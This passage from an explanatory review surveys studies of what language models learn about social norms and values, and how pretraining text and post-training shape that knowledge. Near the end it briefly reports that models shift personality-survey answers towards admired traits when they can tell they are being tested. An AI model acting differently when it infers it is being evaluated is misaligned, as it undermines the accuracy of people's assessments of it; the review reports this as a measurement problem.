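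The language of the prompt made some difference. In a smaller test with 16 societies, asking in the local language restored between 22% and 69% of the missing variation, depending on the model, and raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. In a separate test, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of those countries' languages. The answers varied more than they did with English prompts, but the variation matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and no model reproduced the difference between those two countries in either English or Arabic.

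When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the US estimates were the second closest. The answers were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. The models therefore default to their own version of American norms, which may differ from the real ones.

UMass (2026) also found that GPT-4o estimated the moral concerns of Western nations more accurately than those of others. In the 90-society study, errors were smaller for more developed countries, but most of that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how typical each country's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. They did not compare errors with press freedom or censorship, so the study can't show whether state control affects models' estimates of everyday norms as it affects their answers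 about political leaders.

### Why do models know more about kissing than about talking?

The models' knowledge of cultural differences varied greatly with the behaviour. The survey had asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it. The possible answers included that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate and that it made no sense. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5, and the other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order.

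| Behaviour | Correlation with the survey across societies | Share of these three concerns that were about vulgarity |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 13% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading the newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The link with vulgarity remained after Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how much societies vary. This control matters because societies might differ more about kissing, which would make the pattern easier to learn. The researchers first noticed the link in GPT-5, registered it as a prediction, and then confirmed it in the other three models.

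They suggest that people discuss cultural differences about vulgar behaviour more explicitly, so the training data contain more about them. This fits reporting bias well. A traveller who gets into trouble for kissing in public might write about it, but hardly anyone writes that passengers in one country are slightly less keen on newspapers than passengers in another.

The evidence doesn't prove it, however, because nobody counted how often the training text mentions any of these behaviours. A model could also estimate attitudes to kissing from what it has learned about a country's religion and politics, without having read about kissing there. It couldn't make the same kind of inference about newspapers. And the pattern rests on only 15 behaviours, of which kissing, flirting and swearing stand out, so Eriksson and colleagues call their interpretation provisional. A researcher could test it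 with an open model by counting the passages in its training text that mention each behaviour in each country, then checking whether the counts predict the model's accuracy.

Swearing was among the behaviours whose acceptability GPT-5 judged most accurately. If developers had used a word blocklist like C4's, models might be expected to know especially little about where swearing is acceptable. The result is therefore some evidence that filters have not wiped out what models learn about a subject. It is weak evidence, because people can discuss swearing without using swear words, and outsiders don't know which filters OpenAI used.

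### Between the typical and the ideal

A model may have learned what is typical and still give a different answer. In the "glubbing" experiment, numbers drifted towards whichever amounts had good grades. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of that work, reports that GPT-4 accurately gave the average of the 100 examples whether the good grades went to high or low amounts. Its answers drifted only when it was asked for the first number that came to mind. GPT-4 therefore had the right information but departed from it when choosing an example. The prompts also specified whether glubbing was healthy, so some of the answers may have been closer to advice than to a random pick.

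For real activities, the researchers asked for the average, the ideal and the first number that came to mind, each in a separate conversation. Their measure of drift simplifies to

drift = (average − answer) / (average − ideal)

A drift of 0 means that the answer matches the average, and a drift of 1 means that it matches the ideal. With the randomness in its output turned off, GPT-4 gave 3.5 hours as the average amount of television people watch in a day and 2 hours as the ideal. Asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave 2.5, which is a drift of (3.5 − 2.5) / (3.5 − 2), or 0.67.

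In the main run of that early version, 24 of 36 concepts drifted towards the ideal. This result is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 mostly gave small numbers regardless of the question, including 3.7 for the calories in a day and 3.2 for the hours of sleep in a night. The ideal was zero for 19 of the 36 concepts, such as lies and parking tickets, so almost any small number could count as drift towards the ideal. The glubbing experiment doesn't have this flaw, because it compared different grades for the same kind of activity.

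Drift could make a model's picture of punishment too harsh even if its corpus were perfectly accurate. Rearranging the formula gives

answer = average + drift × (ideal − average)

Suppose a model has correctly learned that 10% of strangers confront a litterer, but its ideal is that 50% should. With a drift of 0.25, it would behave as if 20% did, twice the true rate. These numbers are invented, but an upward drift is plausible because the models in NormReact favoured confrontation when asked what onlookers should do.

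This probably explains only part of the NormReact results, because Rai and colleagues asked explicitly what people would do, and GPT-4 was accurate when asked explicitly for an average. Drift seems more likely to matter when a model writes a story about a bystander, or plays one in a simulation, without being asked for an average. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, GPT-4 acted as a virtual doctor and tended to recommend shorter recovery times than its own average, in line with its ideal. The researchers leave open whether such ideals come from the corpus or from later training.

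### Is it right, do people do it, and would the model?

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses questions that distinguish common behavior from approved behavior. In each dilemma, someone witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud, at one of four levels of severity, committed by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, answered three questions about these cases across 1,296 prompts, each run three times.

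| Question | Share of "yes" answers | Effect of a closer relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Is it right to report it? | Above 90% | Small |
| Do people report it? | About 50% | Large fall |
| Do you report it? | Above 90% | Small |

In one case, the witness's best friend breaks into a home and steals valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the burglary is right, because of the harm to others and the need for justice. But it also answered that people don't report it, because loyalty and the fear of betraying a friend stop them.

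These models clearly distinguish what is right from what people do, at least when the question makes the difference plain. A researcher who probed a model's values by asking only what it would do would get nearly the same answers as by asking what is right, and might wrongly conclude that the model predicts everyone would turn in their friends.

Models predict much more restraint here than in NormReact, possibly because the conflict between loyalty and justice is a familiar theme in novels, journalism and psychology. Writers often say outright that people protect their friends and explain why, but they rarely explain why people ignore litter. If that is the reason, models should be best at predicting the kinds of silence that people have written about, but no study has directly compared these with the kinds that people rarely write about.

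It is also unclear whether 50% is a good estimate. As a check, four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and the models' predictions correlated well with their answers (above 0.74), with an average gap of about 23 percentage points. But *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* describes the annotators' task as deciding whether someone *should* report each case, so their answers are a poor test of predictions about what people do. A better test would compare the predictions with how often witnesses actually report friends and strangers. Police records alone can't supply those rates, because they leave out crimes that witnesses didn't report.

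## Do the errors come from the training text or from later training?

The commercial models that expected too much punishment in NormReact had already been through post-training. Their errors could have come from the training text, the post-training or the wording of the questions. The attribution problem is to work out which of these caused the errors.

### Different causes, same answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out in theory how a common form of post-training changes a model. A reward model, which has learned from ratings of answers, gives each possible answer a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely while keeping the model fairly close to where it started:

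P(answer after post-training) ∝ P(answer before) × e^(β × reward)

β sets how much the reward counts. When two answers compete, post-training multiplies the odds between them by e^(β × difference in reward). The table applies this to the litter example, again with invented numbers.

| Corpus and post-training | Confrontation predicted by the base model | Change in the odds | Confrontation predicted by the assistant |
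|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate corpus, post-training that favours confrontation | 10% | × 30 | 77% |
| Corpus with too many confrontations, neutral post-training | 77% | × 1 | 77% |
| Corpus with too many confrontations, post-training that favours restraint | 77% | ÷ 30 | 10% |

The first two assistants give the same wrong answer for different reasons. The third gives the right answer even though its base model is badly wrong, and different wording might bring the error back. Testing the base models would distinguish the three cases, but the companies behind the best-known assistants rarely release theirs, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

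### Predicting what people do in games

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of open models, each made up of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The study tested how well the models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In another, a buyer decided 20 times whether to trust a seller's description of a product.

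For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the history of the game so far. They then read off the probabilities of the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject":

predicted chance of accepting = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)]

The better model in each pair was the one whose predictions correlated more strongly with what people did. The researchers also compared the models on games that people played only once and on choices between two lotteries.

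| Decisions to predict | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may lie | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Two simple games repeated for 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| Simple games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The totals leave out pairs in which either model put too little probability on the permitted answers, or in which neither model predicted people even moderately well. This left only 235 of 480 possible comparisons in the multi-round games, but base models also predicted people better under looser and stricter cut-offs.

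Post-trained models normally receive their prompts in a chat format, which could have put them at a disadvantage. But base models still won five times as often when both models in a pair received the same plain text. They also won more often when the model was told to predict what a human would do, or to play a selfish or an emotional person.

The winner changed within single games. In bargaining, post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on. The first-round result suggests that post-training did not simply damage the models, since that should have made them worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models better at predicting behaviour that fits a normative theory and worse at predicting what people do once they have a history with each other, when they retaliate, return favours and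 bluff.

In this argument, "normative" refers both to answers that raters approve of and reward, such as fair and cooperative ones, and to closeness to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The researchers measured the second in the one-shot games. Post-trained models' predictions correlated with the equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models. But in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players betray each other at equilibrium, which few raters would praise. The result is therefore better evidence that post-trained models predict the textbook answer than that they predict approved conduct. Shapira and colleagues also suggest that post-training may reinforce the standard solutions because textbooks discuss one-shot games so often.

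It is hard to say which kind of model would better predict a bystander's reaction to litter, because strangers at a bus stop have no history, as in the one-shot games, but neighbours who have argued about rubbish for years do. The human players also played against language models, though the researchers hadn't told them so for certain. Running NormReact on pairs of base and post-trained models would be a more direct test, because it would show whether the excess punishment existed before post-training.

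### How much of the starting model survives?

Shapira and colleagues showed that post-training changes predictions, but other experiments have found that differences between pretrained models survive it. The most useful design is in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025). They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of example instructions and answers. They ran each combination with three random seeds to see how much the results varied by chance.

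The researchers then tested every model for 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much of a budget to spend on something, with and without first asking whether it would spend more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each model's 32 scores form its profile.

To find out whether biases come from pretraining or instruction data, Itzhak and colleagues tested whether models had more similar bias profiles when they shared a pretrained model or when they shared instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are compact and far apart. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Pretraining clearly mattered more, but 0.104 is still low, so the groups were loose. The researchers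 found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had trained.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in their corpora, so the experiment shows the influence of the whole pretrained model, but not how much of that influence came from the text.

Christian and colleagues found that reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model, similarly inherit preferences from that model. They had ten reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave them to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The Gemma and Llama base models already differed in the same direction.

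The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. It took about 100,000 or more rated pairs of answers to largely remove it, but that many did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. This complicates the formula for post-training, because the reward also depends partly on pretraining. A researcher who attributes the whole difference between an assistant and its base model to post-training may be including effects of the reward model's own pretraining.

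### Telling a friend about a bad cake

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how people and models balance honesty against kindness, which is closer to manners than anchoring or one-word answers are. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake that the speaker would give one star out of five, and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses among eight remarks (four descriptions and their negations). People who want to be both informative and kind often choose an indirect remark such as "not amazing".

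Psychologists had already built a mathematical model of these choices. In simplified form, it is

P(remark) ∝ e^(α × U)

U = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

"Information" is how well the remark conveys the true opinion, and "kindness" is how good it makes the listener feel. "Impression" is how well it conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to show. α sets how consistently the speaker picks the remark with the highest total. Murthy and colleagues could track the weights during post-training by fitting them to a language model's choices.

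Murthy and colleagues trained two models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on two sets of feedback with two training methods, for eight combinations in all. The weights on information, kindness and impression changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback designed partly to reward truthfulness raised the weight on information in both models, and feedback that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on kindness. But Qwen generally kept a higher weight on information than Llama, and a lower one on impression, whatever the feedback or method. The researchers conclude that the choice of base model and pretraining data "may have an outsized impact" compared with the feedback or training method.

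With one of the training methods, however, all four combinations ended up projecting about the same balance of honesty and kindness. A bigger problem for attributing the lasting difference to pretraining is that the "base models" were Qwen2.5-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, which their developers had already post-trained. The difference could come from their corpora, from that earlier post-training, or from both. The experiment does show that a model's starting point can still affect how it handles everyday politeness after a round of feedback.

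### What later training can overwrite

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives post-training a larger role. The researchers started with true base models and, at many points during training, asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Answers changed fast during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. When one version of Llama 3 was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutral answers rose by only one point and supportive ones by 15. The training examples that touched on the test topics leaned the same way, with 72%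 neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, hardly changed these positions. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the data, since the two answers in a pair usually took much the same position and differed in style. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, one method, DPO, shifted the model's positions a great deal.

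Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the balance of opinion directly. They wrote training examples from survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained three base models on 11 mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, and calculated

agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

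If training copied the mixture, a mixture with 70% of its answers from one group would produce an agreement of 0.7 with that group. On reworded versions of training questions, agreement was more extreme than the mixture for every model and every sequence of training methods. Having the models reason before answering mostly removed this exaggeration. On questions the training had not covered, agreement shifted in the same direction, but by less.

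Liu and colleagues also tried to undo these preferences. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture restored equal agreement, even in models that had started at one extreme. A balanced round of DPO changed the models little, and in some training sequences that included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, no mixture restored balance.

These results conflict less with the evidence for pretraining than they seem to. In the formula for post-training, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the base model, because e⁰ = 1. Ordinary preference data rarely reward one position over another, so the base model's positions survive, but training on examples that take a clear position can shift them quickly. The studies agree that a model's starting point leaves traces, and that how easily later training removes them depends on its data. The studies also measured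 different things, and a model may learn to give neutral answers about immigration without changing its predictions of what people will do.

Post-training data probably contain few examples about litter or phone calls on trains, which is a reason to expect that post-training won't change what a base model has learned about such norms. But a habit learned from the examples can spread to subjects they don't cover. An assistant that has learned to give firm moral answers about theft and fraud may give them about litter too.

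Values can even spread through text that expresses no opinion. Liu and colleagues took models with a known political, religious or educational leaning, had them answer ordinary test questions, including school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the leaning. A developer who trains a model on the output of another company's model could therefore give it a skew that came from a corpus neither the developer nor an auditor has seen.

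### One model, different text

Cross-corpus value probing tests the effect of text more directly. Researchers train the same model on different corpora, or continue its training on them, and compare the answers. In an early example, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues further pretrained existing models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media. The models' political leanings tended to shift towards those of the text. The Llama 2 experiment on Chinese state media is the clearest recent example because it also controlled for language and topic.

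In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, with their training corpora, which do not overlap. They sampled documents from each corpus and classified their positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. They then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 statements on the same issues.

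Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus. In the pretraining data, the ratio was between 1.7 and 2.6 to 1. The positions of corpora and models correlated at 0.88 on average. The correlation was already above 0.9 for the base version of OLMo 3, before any post-training, but for Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

Ceron and colleagues describe this as an association and don't claim that the text caused the models' positions. There is a further reason for caution. The pretraining corpora correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches its own corpus will also match the others. If a model correlates with corpus A at 0.92, and A correlates with corpus B at 0.96, the lowest possible correlation between the model and B is

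0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²) × (1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.77

The model would therefore be a fairly good fit for a corpus it had never trained on. Researchers can't tell from three similar corpora what would happen if the text were different, so they need to change the text on purpose.

Comparisons of finished assistants from different companies are even weaker evidence. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) put 200 questions about individualism and respect for hierarchy to GPT-4 and a Chinese model. One question asks whether an employee should put a personal project ahead of helping the team meet a deadline. GPT-4's answers were individualist and the Chinese model's were collectivist, and the researchers concluded that models mirror the culture of their training text.

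As with the refusals that Pan and Xu measured, the gap could come from any stage of development, and a comparison of only two models can't separate the effect of the training text from the effects of their other differences. The researchers also asked each question only once, with a setting that makes answers partly random. It is also unclear which Chinese model they tested, because the abstract names ERNIE Bot while the methods section mentions ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen only as examples.

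### How reliable are the questions?

All these comparisons assume that a model's answers are stable enough to measure. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 questions from the World Values Survey to a range of open models and changed only details that shouldn't matter. They started the model's answer with a set phrase or added an unrelated example question. They also reversed the order of the options and replaced labels such as A and B with numbers.

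The answers often changed, whichever of the three common methods was used to read them: the probability of the option's label, the probability of the whole written option, or a sample of generated text. Larger models were steadier, and the probability of the whole option was the steadiest measure. In some models, the letter A with a space before it is a different token from A without one, and scoring the wrong version could change more than half of the answers.

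Sampling also hides uncommon behaviour. Suppose a model correctly gives confrontation a probability of 10% and inaction 90%. Researchers often generate five answers at a "temperature" of 0.7, a setting that favours the likelier options. The chance of confrontation in each answer becomes

0.1^(1/0.7) / [0.1^(1/0.7) + 0.9^(1/0.7)] ≈ 4%

All five answers will then show inaction 81% of the time, and the model will appear to think that nobody ever objects.

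Even stable answers may be a poor guide to what a model would do. Shen and colleagues compared models' stated values with the models' ratings of actions in concrete situations, such as whether a couple should take in elderly parents or find them a care home nearby. The correlations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. GPT-4 wrote the situations, so poor examples may explain some of the mismatch.

Models may also answer differently because they are being tested. In *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys* (2024), Salecha and colleagues varied how many questions they gave a model at once. When a model had enough questions to infer that it was taking a personality test, its answers moved towards traits people admire. The same could happen with a long list of questions about manners, so researchers would do better to ask each one in a separate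 conversation.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people. Each model's answers varied with the wording but clustered around a stable average. Most of these averages were further from every country's average than any two countries' averages were from each other, and they leaned towards openness and optimism. The researchers attribute this idealised pattern to post-training. That is plausible, but comparing models with people can't establish it, because training text in which people present themselves at their best could produce the same pattern.

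Question wording that skews answers matters less when researchers compare two versions of one model. If a question makes both versions sound harsher by the same amount, the difference between them stays the same. In an audit of a single assistant, the effect of the wording remains in the result.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether moderation changes what models learn about norms, researchers would need to train identical models on text that differs only in moderation. They could collect posts from a forum as people publish them, record which ones the moderators later remove, and build three corpora:

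- every post
- only the posts that moderators left up
- every post except a random selection, equal in length to the removed ones

The third corpus controls for the amount of text. If the model trained on moderated posts differed from both of the others, the difference would be due to which posts the moderators removed.

The effect of monitoring is harder to isolate, because moderators act on finished posts while monitoring changes what people write. Researchers could randomly assign groups of volunteers to chats that a manager can or can't read, then train separate models on the two sets of chats. But volunteers who have agreed to share their chats know that researchers will read them, so Labov's observer's paradox applies here too. The experiment could compare more monitoring with less, but it would have no unmonitored text.

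The researchers would then need to ask each model three kinds of question about everyday situations: what people do, what they approve of, and how others respond to a breach. It would be best to compare the answers with observed behaviour, since survey answers include people's mistakes about each other. The researchers would also have to train each version several times, because the effects of wording and random seeds could easily hide small differences. In the earlier calculation for the litter example, fear of surveillance lowered confrontation's share of written accounts only from 77% to between 71% and 75%.

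Itzhak and colleagues call pretraining the same model on different corpora "costly and unrealistic", but it is feasible for small models. Researchers have done it with models of about a billion parameters, in experiments that filtered toxic text or added 4chan posts. Those experiments come closest to the one needed here, but they did not test what the models had learned about norms. Models that small may also answer questions about norms too poorly to reveal a difference. Researchers could instead continue pretraining a larger model, but the forum posts would then have more influence than they would in an ordinary corpus.

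Finally, the researchers could give every version the same post-training and repeat the questions. If the base models differed and the finished chatbots did not, moderation would matter to developers who build on base models, but much less to people who use the chatbots.
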